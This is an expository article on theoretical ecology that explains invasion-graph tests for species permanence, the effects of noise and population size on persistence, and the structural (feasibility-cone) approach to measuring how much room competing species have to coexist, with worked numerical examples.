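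One of Hofbauer and Schreiber's examples has five competitors, each with an intrinsic growth rate of 1. If species 1 disappears, species 5 dies out too, and species 2, 3 and 4 remain. Species 1 can invade these three at a rate of 0.40, while species 5 would decline at a rate of 0.05. When species 1 returns, it drives out species 3 and 4. Species 5 can then invade the remaining pair at a rate of 0.33, after which species 3 and 4 come back one at a time. The ordinary test can't be applied to species 1 or species 5, because in each case the other four species don't coexist on their own. But the invasion graph has no cycles and every species passes step 5, so the community is permanent.

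The theorem also covers changing environments. Hofbauer and Schreiber computed invasion graphs for three microbes competing for a single resource in a vessel whose flow rises and falls periodically. With a steady flow, only one species survives. With fluctuations of amplitude 0.3, all three persist, but at 0.325 species 3 can't invade the other two, and at 0.275 species 2 can't invade the other two. At 0.2, species 3 alone keeps out both others. *Coexistence and Extinction in Flow-Kick Systems* (2025) extends the theorem to populations that suffer repeated sudden disturbances.

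### The three-species example again

The earlier community of three species, which has a stable equilibrium but fails the ordinary test, gives the following list.

| Residents | Their abundances | Growth rate of species 1 | Growth rate of species 2 | Growth rate of species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +0.550 | +0.610 | +0.420 |
| 1 | 0.55 | resident | +0.170 | +0.035 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.121 | resident | −0.007 |
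| 3 | 0.42 | +0.046 | −0.020 | resident |
| 1 and 3 | 0.29 and 0.22 | resident | +0.052 | resident |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 and 0.14 | −0.058 | resident | resident |

Species 1 and 2 have no equilibrium together, so this pair is absent. Neither missing species can invade when species 2 is alone, so the community is not permanent.

The graph also has a cycle from species 3 alone to the pair 1 and 3, then to the pair 2 and 3, and back to species 3 alone. The cycle doesn't change the conclusion, since one uninvadable set is enough. Its second arrow is misleading because the signs of the invasion growth rates allow that change, but in the equations all three species persist when species 2 invades the pair 1 and 3. Species 1 falls to about 0.0007, less than 2% of its equilibrium abundance, before it recovers.

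The order of arrival therefore determines the outcome. The next table assumes that each species arrives in small numbers after the earlier ones have settled.

| Order of arrival | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Species 2 replaces species 1 and keeps out species 3 | Species 2 alone |
| 1, 3, 2 or 3, 1, 2 | Species 1 and 3 settle together, then species 2 joins them | All three |
| 2 first | Neither of the others can enter | Species 2 alone |
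| 3, 2, 1 | Species 2 fails, then species 1 joins species 3 | Species 1 and 3, or all three if species 2 tries again |

Barabás and colleagues were imprecise about when species 1 can join the others from a very low abundance. When species 1 is that rare, the outcome depends on which of species 2 and species 3 is excluding the other. The boundary between these two cases passes through their unstable equilibrium, at abundances of 0.40 and 0.14. If species 2 is excluding species 3, species 1 dies out.

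The repaired test correctly shows that the community isn't permanent, but it doesn't reveal that the three species have a stable equilibrium. Spaak and Schreiber acknowledge that when a community has several stable end points, invasion growth rates help to find those with species missing, but not the one with all species present.

### Species that need numbers to grow

The same limit applies to species with a strong Allee effect, whose populations shrink when they are small because individuals can't find mates or defend themselves in groups. For example, a species with abundance N and per-capita growth rate (N − 0.2)(1 − N) returns to an abundance of 1 after any loss that leaves it above 0.2. When it is very rare, it shrinks at a per-capita rate of about 0.2, so it fails the invasion test even though it could live with its neighbours indefinitely.

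An Allee effect can also make the ordinary test predict coexistence too readily. Spaak and Schreiber describe a model in which two competing species learn about predators from each other's behaviour. Each can invade when the other is common, because the other's alertness protects it, but predators drive both extinct when both are rare. The ordinary test doesn't cover the case where both are rare, but the invasion graph does, because it includes the empty set, which neither species can invade.

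*Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* (Johnson and Hastings, 2022) adds another case in which passing the ordinary test is not enough. Residents can later exclude an invader that succeeded at first, which ecologists call "the resident strikes back". In Spaak and Schreiber's example, a predator invades three competitors and eats two of them. The third competitor, now stronger, excludes the two prey species, and the predator then starves.

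Adler and colleagues argue that the standard theory holds when an Allee effect is too weak to make the invasion growth rate negative, and needs only a slight modification when the effect is strong. A strong Allee effect is a more serious problem here, because a species that can't grow from very low numbers will fail any test for permanence. An ecologist therefore can't use these tests to find out whether such a community will last from its current abundances.

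### Two communities from the field

Spaak and Schreiber tried the procedure on six grassland plants whose competition coefficients other ecologists had estimated. The resulting graph has no cycles and leads to one end state, a set of species that can persist together and that no missing species can enter. This end state contains every species except species 3. Pairwise results would not have predicted this, because in pairs species 6 excludes species 5 and species 4 excludes species 6.

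The ordinary test could not analyse the community because removing species 4 or species 6 causes further extinctions. Species 5, for example, can invade the community of species 1, 2 and 6 only after species 4 has joined it. Spaak and Schreiber found that species 4 greatly increases the niche difference of species 5 but only slightly increases its fitness difference.

To calculate niche and fitness differences here, they split the end state into two groups. If the others stay together without a species, they calculate its niche and fitness differences. If they don't, the species becomes part of the background, like a resource. They set its growth rate to zero, solve for its abundance, and substitute the result into the other species' equations. Doing this to species 3 in the three-species example gives per-capita growth rates of

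species 1: 0.046 − 0.16N₁ − 0.26N₂

species 2: −0.02 + 0.25N₁ + 0.05N₂

Each unit of species 1 directly lowers species 2's growth rate by 0.8, but here it raises it by 0.25, because species 1 also suppresses species 3, a strong competitor of species 2. Competitors can therefore appear as helpers once another species moves into the background. (Spaak and Schreiber's appendix prints a plus sign before the correction to the coefficients, where the substitution gives a minus.)

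The remaining steps follow the definition based on growth rates. Spaak and Schreiber divide each coefficient between two species by that pair's niche overlap, which removes the niche differences, and then compute the no-niche growth rate Z. The niche difference keeps its earlier formula, but the fitness difference becomes −Z/(r − Z), so a positive value now means a disadvantage. A species can invade when its niche difference is larger than its fitness difference. In the first two-species example, species 1 has a niche difference of 0.37 and a fitness difference of 0.21, so it can invade.

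In the grassland, species 1, 2 and 5 persist mainly because of large niche differences, and species 5 also benefits from strong facilitation. Species 3 is a strong competitor, but it is excluded because its niche is too similar to those of the residents. This explains more than the pair results, which show only that species 4 and 5 each exclude it. However, the analysis doesn't give niche and fitness differences for species 4 and 6, even though the community depends on them.

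The second community consists of four yeasts that compete for amino acids in flower nectar, where the sugar concentration fluctuates. Only species 1 and 2 persist, as an earlier analysis of pairs had found. Spaak and Schreiber explain the exclusion of species 3 and 4 differently, by testing them against species 1 and 2 together instead of against each one alone. The fluctuations help the two excluded species in some ways and harm them in others. These effects roughly cancel, so the invasion growth rates are close to what they would be without fluctuations. Each effect is also close to the average of its values against species 1 alone and species 2 alone, so the new method changes little here.

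### When the graph has cycles

In a cycle, the outcome depends on the sizes of the invasion growth rates as well as their signs. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors community, the two absent species have growth rates of 0.5 and 1 − L whenever the third dominates. These add up to +0.2 for L = 1.3, where all three species persist, and −0.2 for L = 1.7, where the community collapses.

Hofbauer generalised this calculation in 1981. A community is permanent if each species can be given a positive weight so that the weighted sum of invasion growth rates is positive at every set with a species missing. A community can also be permanent when no such weights exist. Spaak and Schreiber conjecture that it is enough to find separate weights for each group of sets linked by cycles, but nobody has proved this.

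A stable-looking equilibrium doesn't help either. Beldiman and Halanay (2026), in *A five-species counterexample to the Hofbauer–Kon–Saito conjecture on qualitative permanence*, constructed a Lotka–Volterra community with an equilibrium at which all five species are present. Near extinction, it goes through a cycle of four sets:

- species 4 joins a predator and its prey, species 1 and 3;
- species 2, which benefits from species 4, displaces species 3;
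- species 5, which benefits from species 2, drives out species 4;
- species 3 returns and species 2 and 5 disappear, which restores the starting pair.

Each set of species in the cycle can be invaded by a species missing from it. Even so, from a range of starting points with all five species present, the community approaches the cycle, and the rare species become rarer with each pass. The example disproves a 2008 conjecture that certain conditions on the signs of the interactions guarantee permanence whenever an equilibrium with all species exists.

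Spaak and Schreiber found cycles in only one dataset among the communities they examined. Almost all of those communities consisted of species at the bottom of the food chain, such as plants, and Spaak and Schreiber expect cycles to be more common when predators are included. They say an important open problem is to find food webs that guarantee a graph without cycles.

Bortolan, Kalita and colleagues (2026) gave a partial answer in *Preventing cycles in Lotka-Volterra systems*. They divided each species' interaction coefficients by the strength of its self-limitation, took absolute values, and set the diagonal of the resulting matrix to zero. If the spectral radius of this matrix is below 1, the invasion graph has no cycles, whatever the intrinsic growth rates. Among competitors whose self-limitation is 1, this spectral radius equals collectivity, which measures how strongly indirect effects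 build up. They proved that there are no cycles by finding a weighted sum of invasion growth rates that decreases along every arrow, so no path can return to its starting point.

Bortolan and colleagues' condition becomes very strict as species are added. If all species limit each other with strength 0.5, the number is 0.5 for two species but already 1 for three and 4.5 for ten. The condition then fails, even though symmetric competition of this kind can't produce cycles. For most large communities, an ecologist will still have to draw the graph to check for cycles.

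### How the work grows

A community of n species has up to n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ invasion growth rates, which is 5,120 for ten species and about 10.5 million for twenty. For 100 species, the ordinary test requires 100 resident communities, while the repaired test could require about 6 × 10³¹ growth rates.

Spaak and Schreiber suggest two shortcuts. An algorithm could build the graph from small communities upwards and skip combinations that can't arise. Alternatively, an ecologist could simulate the community without each species in turn, see which species remain, and test whether the missing one can return. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of species, but the simulations need many different starting points to find every set of species that could remain, and they don't check for cycles. The second shortcut therefore loses the guarantee that made the repair worthwhile, though it is still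 better than assuming that the other 99 species all persist.

Every arrow also depends on the sign of an estimated growth rate. In the three-species example, species 3 fails to invade species 2 because its invasion growth rate is just below zero, at −0.007. If its intrinsic growth rate were 0.43 instead of 0.42, it would succeed, and the community with only species 2 would no longer rule out permanence.

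### What the growth rate means in a small, noisy population

The theorem and the invasion growth rate both treat populations as infinitely divisible. Johnson and Hastings explain that an infinite population can lose any number of individuals without dying out, so it always lasts long enough to experience a representative mix of good and bad years. A real population may die out in the first run of bad years.

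In 2020, Pande, Fung and colleagues showed in *Mean growth rate when rare is not a reliable metric for persistence* that a species' invasion growth rate can rise while its expected persistence time falls. This happens because a fluctuating environment can increase both the average growth rate and the risk of a disastrous run of years.

In the lottery model, species compete for vacated space. Suppose 10% of adults die each year and a rare species fills the empty places at either e^σ or e^−σ times its share of the population, with equal chances. For σ = 0.5, its population is multiplied by 1.065 in a good year and 0.961 in a bad one. For σ = 1, the factors are 1.172 and 0.937. The average logarithmic growth rate rises fourfold, from 0.011 to 0.047, but its variance rises almost fivefold, so the average is smaller relative to the variance. *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and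 evolution* (2020) uses the same model to compare the average growth rate with a measure that also includes the strength of the fluctuations.

In *Technical Comment on Pande et al. (2020)*, Adler, Stephen Ellner and others (2020) accepted that persistence time can fall as the invasion growth rate rises. But persistence time increases rapidly with the size of the system only if the invasion growth rate is positive, so they argued that understanding how a community persists should begin with the mechanisms that make that rate positive. In *Invasion growth rate and its relevance to persistence*, Pande, Fung and colleagues (2020) agreed that the sign of the invasion growth rate matters but doubted that its magnitude adds much once the sign is known.

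The disagreement is therefore about what the size of an invasion growth rate means, and it affects much of the research built on Chesson's theory. Ecologists routinely split the rate into contributions from separate mechanisms and call the largest the most important. If a higher rate doesn't mean a species is safer from extinction, that ranking loses much of its meaning. When the graph has no cycles, the repaired test avoids this problem because it uses only the signs of the growth rates.

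The role of population size is clearest when chance births and deaths are the only source of noise. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, calculated how long two equally strong Lotka–Volterra competitors coexist before one dies out. This time grows exponentially with K, the number of individuals the environment can support, unless the species' niches overlap completely, in which case it grows only as a power of K. For a single species, the time to extinction grows roughly as e^K/K, so doubling K from 10 to 20 multiplies it about 11,000-fold.

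A positive invasion growth rate doesn't guarantee that an invasion succeeds, either. In Badali and Zilman's model, the chance of success falls linearly as niche overlap (ρ) increases and hardly depends on population size. A lone invader's expected death rate is ρ times its birth rate, so its lineage has a 1 − ρ chance of escaping early extinction. At an overlap of 0.63, about two out of three such invasions fail by chance.

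Calculations of how long pairs of species coexist in finite populations give some support to both sides. The lower of the two invasion growth rates explained up to 60% of the variation in coexistence times, but pairs with similar rates had times that differed by several orders of magnitude. The rates and the species' equilibrium population sizes together explained over 99%. Adler and colleagues now accept that time to extinction may be the better measure when noise is strong, but maintain that invasion growth rates are generally informative in large systems. *Quantifying invasibility* (Pande, Tsubery and Shnerb, 2022) gives formulas for estimating the chance of a successful invasion from the mean and variance of growth.

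Population size could decide the outcome even in the three-species example, where the equations lead to coexistence if species 2 arrives last. If one unit of abundance stands for 1,000 individuals, species 1's low point of 0.0007 is less than one individual. Species 1 would probably die out before the community reached its stable equilibrium, even though every invader had a positive growth rate.

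## How does the structural approach measure the room for coexistence?

The structural approach measures how far conditions can change before a community loses a species. It holds the interaction matrix fixed, lets the intrinsic growth rates vary, and measures how large a range of growth-rate combinations allows an equilibrium with every species present. An invasion test, even a repaired one, evaluates only one set of parameters, so it can't show that a small drop in one growth rate would eliminate the equilibrium in the three-species example.

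Ecologists had simulated networks of plants and pollinators to learn whether the arrangement of the links helps species persist, and had reached opposite conclusions. In *On the structural stability of mutualistic systems*, Rohr, Saavedra and Bascompte (2014) argued for asking instead which network tolerates the widest range of growth rates. They simulated a real network from Hickling in Norfolk, a randomized version of it, and a version with only competition. With one set of growth rates, the real network kept all its species and the other two lost some. Other sets favoured the randomized network or the one with only competition. A simulation with a single set of growth rates therefore shows only which network suits those rates.

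The structural approach builds on older ideas. In mathematics, a system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations leave its behaviour qualitatively the same, and René Thom brought that idea into biology in 1972. In the 1970s, John Vandermeer studied the growth rates that allow competitors to coexist, and in 1983 Yuri Svirezhev and Dmitrii Logofet described these growth rates as a geometric cone. According to Song's review *Structural stability* (2020), only a few theorists discussed the concept of structural stability in ecology until Rohr and colleagues reformulated it.

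### The cone of feasible growth rates

The coefficients here are absolute losses of growth, as in the consumer-resource model. Growth rates therefore affect which species survive, because a faster-growing species can tolerate more competition.

At an equilibrium with both species present, the losses exactly use up each species' growth rate:

r₁ = a₁₁N₁ + a₁₂N₂

r₂ = a₂₁N₁ + a₂₂N₂

In the first running example (a₁₁ = a₂₂ = 1, a₁₂ = 0.8, a₂₁ = 0.5), these two lines combine into

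(r₁, r₂) = N₁ × (1, 0.5) + N₂ × (0.8, 1)

The two pairs of numbers on the right are the columns of the interaction matrix. Each shows how much one unit of a species reduces the growth of every species, itself included. For any positive abundances N₁ and N₂, the equation gives the growth rates that would sustain them. On a graph with r₁ on one axis and r₂ on the other, the columns are two arrows from the origin, and these growth rates fill the wedge between them. Ecologists call this wedge the feasibility domain. With more species, it becomes a cone with flat sides.

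The arrow (1, 0.5) marks growth rates at which species 1 lives alone and species 2 can just break even, so r₁/r₂ = 2. Along the other arrow the roles are reversed and r₁/r₂ = 0.8. The pair has a feasible equilibrium whenever r₁/r₂ lies between 0.8 and 2. The actual ratio is 1, so species 1 could lose up to 20% of its growth rate before dying out, and species 2 could lose up to half.

The cone depends only on the direction of each column of the interaction matrix. Counting a species in grams instead of individuals changes only the length of its column, so the cone stays the same.

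The same construction works for any model whose equilibrium condition has the form r = aN. Saavedra, Rohr and colleagues (2017), in *A structural approach for understanding multispecies coexistence*, show that this includes a common model of annual plants with a seed bank. In that model, rᵢ becomes the number of seeds a plant produces for each seed lost from the bank, minus 1.

### Structural niche and fitness differences

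Saavedra and colleagues define two quantities from the cone. The structural niche difference, Ω, is the share of all positive growth rates that the cone covers. For two species this is its opening angle divided by 90 degrees:

Ω = (2/π) arcsin[ (a₁₁a₂₂ − a₁₂a₂₁) / (√(a₁₁² + a₂₁²) × √(a₁₂² + a₂₂²)) ]

In the example, the arrows point 26.6 and 51.3 degrees above the horizontal axis. The cone spans 24.8 degrees, so Ω is 0.275. Ω equals 1 when the species don't affect each other, because any positive growth rates are then feasible. Ω is also the probability that a randomly chosen pair of growth rates is feasible, if every direction in the positive quadrant is equally likely.

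The structural fitness difference, θ, is the angle between the actual growth rates and the centre of the cone. To find the centre, scale each column to length 1 and take the average. In the example it points at 39.0 degrees, while equal growth rates point at 45 degrees, so θ is 6.0 degrees. The cone extends 12.4 degrees to either side of its centre, so the pair is inside it, about halfway from the centre to the edge at which species 1 disappears. For any two species that limit themselves more than each other (a₁₁a₂₂ > a₁₂a₂₁), the condition for coexistence is

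θ < 45 × Ω

with θ in degrees. This has the same shape as Chesson's rule, since a larger niche difference allows a larger fitness difference.

The probability depends on what counts as an even spread of growth rates. Svirezhev and Logofet's version makes the growth rates add up to 1 and measures the feasible fraction of the resulting line. In the example, species 1's share of the total can lie between about 0.44 and 0.67, so the probability is 0.22 instead of 0.275.

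Treating all directions as equally likely is a simplification. Song's review gives a more general definition, which compares the feasibility domain with an "environment domain", the growth rates that can occur in a given place. If the local climate keeps r₁/r₂ between 0.7 and 1.2, the cone covers 76% of that range, so coexistence is fairly secure there even though Ω is only 0.275.

### Comparison with Chesson's niche overlap and fitness ratio

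For two species, both approaches start from the same inequality. Multiplying the range 0.8 < r₁/r₂ < 2 by √(a₂₂a₂₁/(a₁₁a₁₂)), which is 0.79 in the example, gives Chesson's range of 0.63 to 1.58. The pair's fitness ratio, also 0.79, falls within that range. The two approaches therefore always agree about whether a pair coexists, but they can disagree about how large its niche difference is.

| a₁₂ | a₂₁ | Chesson's niche difference (1 − ρ) | r₁/r₂ must lie | Ω |
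|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.37 | between 0.63 and 1.58 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.37 | between 0.8 and 2 | 0.28 |
| 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.37 | between 4 and 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 | above 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 4.00 | 0 | 1 | above 4 | 0.16 |

In the first three rows, the upper limit on r₁/r₂ is 2.5 times the lower one. That factor always equals 1/ρ², so Chesson's overlap measures the range of tolerated growth rates as a ratio. Ω measures it as an angle. In the third row, the range from 4 to 10 is a small angle because it lies close to one axis. Species 2 harms species 1 severely in this row, and the pair coexists only if species 1 grows at least four times as fast as species 2. In Chesson's formulas, this imbalance is a fitness difference. In the structural approach, it narrows the cone and so reduces the structural niche difference.

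Whether ρ or Ω is more useful depends on how growth rates vary. If a drought multiplies each species' growth rate by some factor, the ratio of growth rates is the natural scale, and ρ describes the tolerance well. If the two species' growth rates fall in similar ranges, a pair that needs a fourfold difference to coexist will seldom have one, and Ω accounts for this.

The last two rows show a second mismatch. When species 1 has no effect on species 2, ρ is 0 and Chesson's niche difference takes its maximum value of 1, however badly species 2 harms species 1. Ω still varies with the severity of that harm.

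Saavedra and colleagues considered removing the competitive imbalance from Ω by dividing each row of the matrix by the geometric mean of its entries. For two species, the result behaves much like 1 − ρ. They advise against it for larger communities because the division becomes uninformative when a coefficient is close to zero, and because each pair within a community would need its own scaling, which would make the pairs' niche differences impossible to compare.

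The cone can also be measured when Chesson's overlap, ρ, is undefined. If one species helps another that harms it, a₁₂a₂₁ is negative and ρ would be the square root of a negative number. *Evolution in Response to an Abiotic Stress Shapes Species Coexistence* used the feasibility domain because its fitted models contained many weak helpful effects. Changing a₁₂ in the running example from 0.8 to −0.2 widens the cone to cover 70% of the positive quadrant.

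### Feasible does not mean stable

A cone exists even for species that cannot coexist. In an example from Rohr and colleagues, two competitors each limit themselves with strength 0.5 and the other with strength 1, and both have a growth rate of 1. They have an equilibrium at abundances of 0.67 each, but it is unstable, so there is a priority effect.

For two species, it is enough to check that a₁₁a₂₂ exceeds a₁₂a₂₁, but the problem is larger with three. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors community, L measures how much the winner of each pairing harms the loser. Ω is 0.10 at L = 1.3, where all three species persist, and 0.16 at L = 1.7, where the community collapses. Equal growth rates sit exactly at the centre of both cones, so Ω and θ together make the community that collapses look safer.

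Saavedra and colleagues study interaction matrices for which any feasible equilibrium attracts the community from every starting point. A sufficient condition is that the sum of the matrix and its transpose has only positive eigenvalues. This condition depends only on the interactions, so an ecologist can check it once and then vary the growth rates freely. Many stable communities fail it, so failing it does not show that a community is unstable.

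In large competitive communities with random competition coefficients, a feasible equilibrium is almost surely stable against any disturbance short of extinction. *Robust coexistence in competitive ecological communities* (Lechón-Alonso, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) shows this by gradually raising the strength with which species limit themselves. As the number of species increases, the probability that the community becomes stable before it becomes feasible approaches 1. The result doesn't apply to small communities or to those with a particular structure, and the rock-paper-scissors example is both small and structured.

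Song points out that the structural approach isn't limited to feasibility. One could also measure the range of growth rates that gives permanence, or hold the growth rates fixed and measure the range of interaction coefficients. Song also describes a trade-off in which communities that tolerate more change in their growth rates tolerate less change in their interactions.

### Three species and more

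With three species, the growth rates fill a three-dimensional space, and the three columns of the matrix are the edges of a cone with three flat sides. Dividing the three growth rates by their sum turns every combination into a point in a triangle, which can be drawn on paper. At each corner, only one species has a nonzero growth rate, and in the middle all three rates are equal. The cone appears as a smaller triangle inside this one, with one corner for each column.

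For n species, Saavedra and colleagues compute Ω as

Ω = (2ⁿ |det a| / πⁿᐟ²) ∫ exp(−Nᵀaᵀa N) dN

where the integral runs over all positive abundances N, and det a is the determinant, whose size is the volume of the box that has the columns as its edges. The formula is easier to understand as a thought experiment. Draw each growth rate at random from a bell curve centred on zero, so that no direction is more likely than another. Solve r = aN for the abundances. The integral, with the determinant and the power of π, gives the probability that they all come out positive. Positive growth rates make up only 1/2ⁿ of all directions, and the factor 2ⁿ corrects for this, so that Ω is 1 when species don't interact.

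The centre is again the average of the columns after scaling each to length 1, and θ is the angle between this centre and the vector of actual growth rates. Unlike Chesson's fitness ratio, θ is a single number for the whole community.

For the three-species community that fails the invasion test, Ω is 0.0035, so only about 1 in 280 random combinations of growth rates would be feasible. If the growth rates of species 1 and 2 stay the same, species 3's growth rate must lie between 0.414 and 0.435. Below this range species 1 dies out, and above it species 2 does.

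The rule θ < 45 × Ω no longer applies. In this community θ is 3.4 degrees. A circular cone with the same Ω would reach only 2.4 degrees from its centre, so the community would fall outside it. The real cone contains the community because the cone is long and thin. Saavedra and colleagues generated 20,000 random communities with stable interactions and found that communities with the same Ω and θ could keep different numbers of species. High Ω and low θ make coexistence more likely, but with three or more species the only sure test is to solve for the abundances.

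### A community compared with its pairs

The triangle also shows how far coexistence depends on indirect effects. Each pair of species has its own feasibility domain, which restricts the ratio of their two growth rates and ignores the third. The region where the domains of all pairs overlap contains the growth rates at which every pair could coexist in isolation. Saavedra and colleagues call its share of all positive growth rates Ωₐₗₗ and compare it with Ω in two ways:

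- the community-pair differential is Ω − Ωₐₗₗ, which is positive when the whole community has more room than its pairs would suggest;
- the community-pair overlap is the fraction of the community's domain that lies inside the pairs' region.

They illustrate the possibilities with three matrices. In each matrix, every species limits itself with strength 1. The first column below lists the other coefficients in the order a₁₂, a₁₃, a₂₁, a₂₃, a₃₁, a₃₂. The remaining columns follow from their definitions.

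| Coefficients between species | Ω | Ωₐₗₗ | Differential | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| 1.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 1.6, 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 | +0.18 | 0 |

In the first community, the growth rates at which every pair of species coexists form a hexagon. The growth rates at which all three coexist form a triangle that joins every other corner of the hexagon. In the slivers outside the triangle, every pair coexists but the trio doesn't. With growth rates of 1.2, 0.65 and 1, for example, species 2 can live with either competitor but not with both. The standard invasion test works throughout the triangle, because removing any one species leaves two that can coexist.

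In the second community, 23% of the triangle lies outside the pairs' region. At growth rates of 1.18, 0.92 and 0.40, for example, species 2 alone would settle at an abundance of 0.92 and reduce species 3's growth rate by 0.46, making it negative. Without species 1, species 2 therefore excludes species 3. Species 1 prevents this because it harms species 2 ten times as much as it harms species 3. With all three present, species 2 falls to 0.3 and species 3 persists at 0.2.

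In the third community, no set of growth rates allows every pair to coexist. Species 1 and 2 can coexist only if r₁ is more than 1.5 times r₂, and species 2 and 3 only if r₂ is more than 0.6 times r₃, so r₁ would have to be more than 0.9 times r₃. But species 1 and 3 can coexist only if r₁ is less than 0.625 times r₃. Even so, the trio has the largest feasibility domain of the three communities. At growth rates of 0.75, 0.55 and 1, near the centre of the cone, the pairs form a rock-paper-scissors loop and the three species settle at abundances of about 0.29, 0.28 and 0.40. The matrix also meets the sufficient condition for stability, so the community reaches these abundances from any starting point.

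Indirect effects can be present even when the differential is near zero, because a community's domain can be the same size as the pairs' region but lie entirely outside it. Saavedra and colleagues therefore report both the differential and the overlap between the two regions.

### How the domain shrinks as species join

Adding competitors usually leaves less room for coexistence. In the earlier example of diffuse competition, where every species limits the others half as strongly as it limits itself, all n species have positive abundances if each one's growth rate exceeds n/(n + 1) of the average. The last column of the table uses Svirezhev and Logofet's measure, which has a simple exact value for this example.

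| Number of species | Lowest growth rate that survives, relative to the average | Feasible share of growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 75% | 1 in 16 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 in 1,296 |
| 10 | 91% | 1 in 2.4 billion |

Some of this fall occurs simply because more species have to persist at once. If each species after the first had an independent 1-in-3 chance, all ten species would persist in about one in 20,000 draws. The rest of the fall reflects a real loss of tolerance, shown in the middle column. Because of the first effect, raw values of Ω are of little use for comparing communities of different sizes. For example, a drop from 1 in 3 to 1 in 16 when a third species is added doesn't mean that each species has become five times as vulnerable.

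In *The geometry of coexistence in large ecosystems*, Grilli, Adorisio and colleagues (2015) showed that in large communities with random interactions, the size of the domain depends on the number of species, the mean and variance of the interactions, and the correlation between the effects two species have on each other. Who interacts with whom makes little further difference. Adding species or links shrinks the domain when the average interaction is harmful and enlarges it when the average interaction is beneficial. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) reports a similar result for a random model. With interactions of moderate strength, the probability that all species have positive abundances falls exponentially with the number of species, regardless of the random growth rates drawn. With weak interactions, it approaches either one or zero, depending on the growth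 rates.

Grilli and colleagues also applied the method to 89 mutualistic networks, such as those of plants and their pollinators, and 15 food webs. They used the recorded links between species and drew the interaction strengths at random. The formula for random networks predicted the size of the domain well for the mutualistic networks, but food webs had smaller domains than random networks with similar interactions. They suspect that this is because groups of species in a food web interact with the rest in similar ways.

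### Shape, and which species goes first

Two domains of the same size can differ in shape, as two triangles of equal area can. Grilli and colleagues describe the shape by the lengths of its sides, one for each pair of species. Each length is the angle between the pair's columns in the interaction matrix, so a side is short when the two species have similar effects on the rest of the community. In the three-species community that fails the invasion test, the sides measure 4.7 degrees for species 1 and 2, 8.4 for species 2 and 3, and 11.2 for species 1 and 3. Even a small change in growth rates can remove a species if it cuts across the narrow part of such a domain. The domains of mutualistic networks were about the expected size but had far more uneven sides than those of random networks, so mutualistic networks should be unusually sensitive to changes in some directions.

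Each side of the domain marks the growth rates at which a particular species dies out, so the distance to each side also shows which species are at risk. The actual growth rates of the three-species community are 0.35 degrees from the side where species 1 disappears, 0.84 degrees from the side for species 2, and 5.1 degrees from the side for species 3.

*Structural asymmetry in biotic interactions as a tool to understand and predict ecological persistence* (Allen-Perkins, García-Callejas and colleagues, 2023) measures each species' own risk of exclusion in a way that doesn't depend on current growth rates. The measure assumes that disturbances push equally in all directions. Species i's exclusion probability, the chance that it is the first to be excluded, is the share of the domain that lies closer to its side than to any other. For a small triangle, this is the length of that species' side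 divided by the perimeter.

| | Side on which the species disappears | Exclusion probability |
|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | 8.4 degrees | 35% |
| Species 2 | 11.2 degrees | 46% |
| Species 3 | 4.7 degrees | 19% |

Based on the interaction matrix alone, species 2 is the most vulnerable, but species 1 is closer to extinction at the community's actual growth rates. Preventing the next extinction therefore requires the distances, whereas the probabilities are better for comparing communities whose growth rates are unknown or changing.

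The index J′ measures how evenly the risk of exclusion is spread among species. It is the Shannon diversity of the exclusion probabilities divided by its maximum, so it equals 1 when all species are equally exposed and approaches 0 when nearly all the risk falls on one. Here it is 0.95. *Time-varying ecological interactions characterise equilibrium and stability* (2025) tracks J′ alongside Ω in communities whose interactions change with the environment, because the total room for coexistence can stay the same while the risk shifts onto fewer species.

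### Robustness and limiting factors

The cone is calculated from a given interaction matrix. Meszéna, Gyllenberg and colleagues (2005) had already studied a similar question about robustness in *Competitive Exclusion and Limiting Similarity*, but their theory starts with the limiting factors that produce the interactions. They define the robustness of coexistence as the volume of parameter values that permit it.

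Two lists of numbers describe each species. Its impact vector C says how much one individual changes each limiting factor, for example how fast it depletes each food. Its sensitivity vector S says how much its growth responds when each factor changes. The harm that species j does to species i is then the sum, over all factors, of what j does to the factor times how much i minds:

aᵢⱼ = Sᵢ · Cⱼ

The structural approach measures the robustness of coexistence by the volume of the set of growth rates that would sustain abundances between zero and some maximum. Meszéna and colleagues show that this volume equals the volume of the set of abundances multiplied by the determinant of the interaction matrix, so the room for coexistence shrinks to zero as the determinant approaches zero.

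With two species and two factors, the determinant is the area of the parallelogram formed by the impact vectors times the area of the one formed by the sensitivity vectors. For the two consumers that eat two resources at rates (2, 1) and (1, 2), both areas are 3, so the determinant is 9, and their growth rates may differ by up to 25% in either direction. If their sensitivities stay the same but their impacts converge to (1.6, 1.4) and (1.4, 1.6), the impact area shrinks to 0.6 and the determinant to 1.8, and the growth rates may differ by less than 5%. The effect would be the same if the sensitivities converged instead and the impacts stayed the same. Two species therefore have little room to coexist if either their impacts or their sensitivities are very similar, even if the other differs.

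If there are more species than limiting factors, the determinant is zero and the cone collapses into a flat sheet. Three species on two factors can still have an equilibrium, but only at precisely tuned growth rates that any disturbance would upset. The old rule that a habitat can't support more species than it has limiting factors therefore holds for robust coexistence.

Ω depends only on the directions of the columns, whereas the determinant also depends on their lengths. Halving every coefficient therefore leaves Ω unchanged but cuts the determinant for two species to a quarter. Meszéna and colleagues want the measure to reflect this change. In their theory, species coexist robustly because changes in abundance can compensate for changes in the environment, and when every interaction is weak, the same change in abundance compensates for less. They also extend the result to models with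 curved responses, using the local slopes in place of fixed coefficients.

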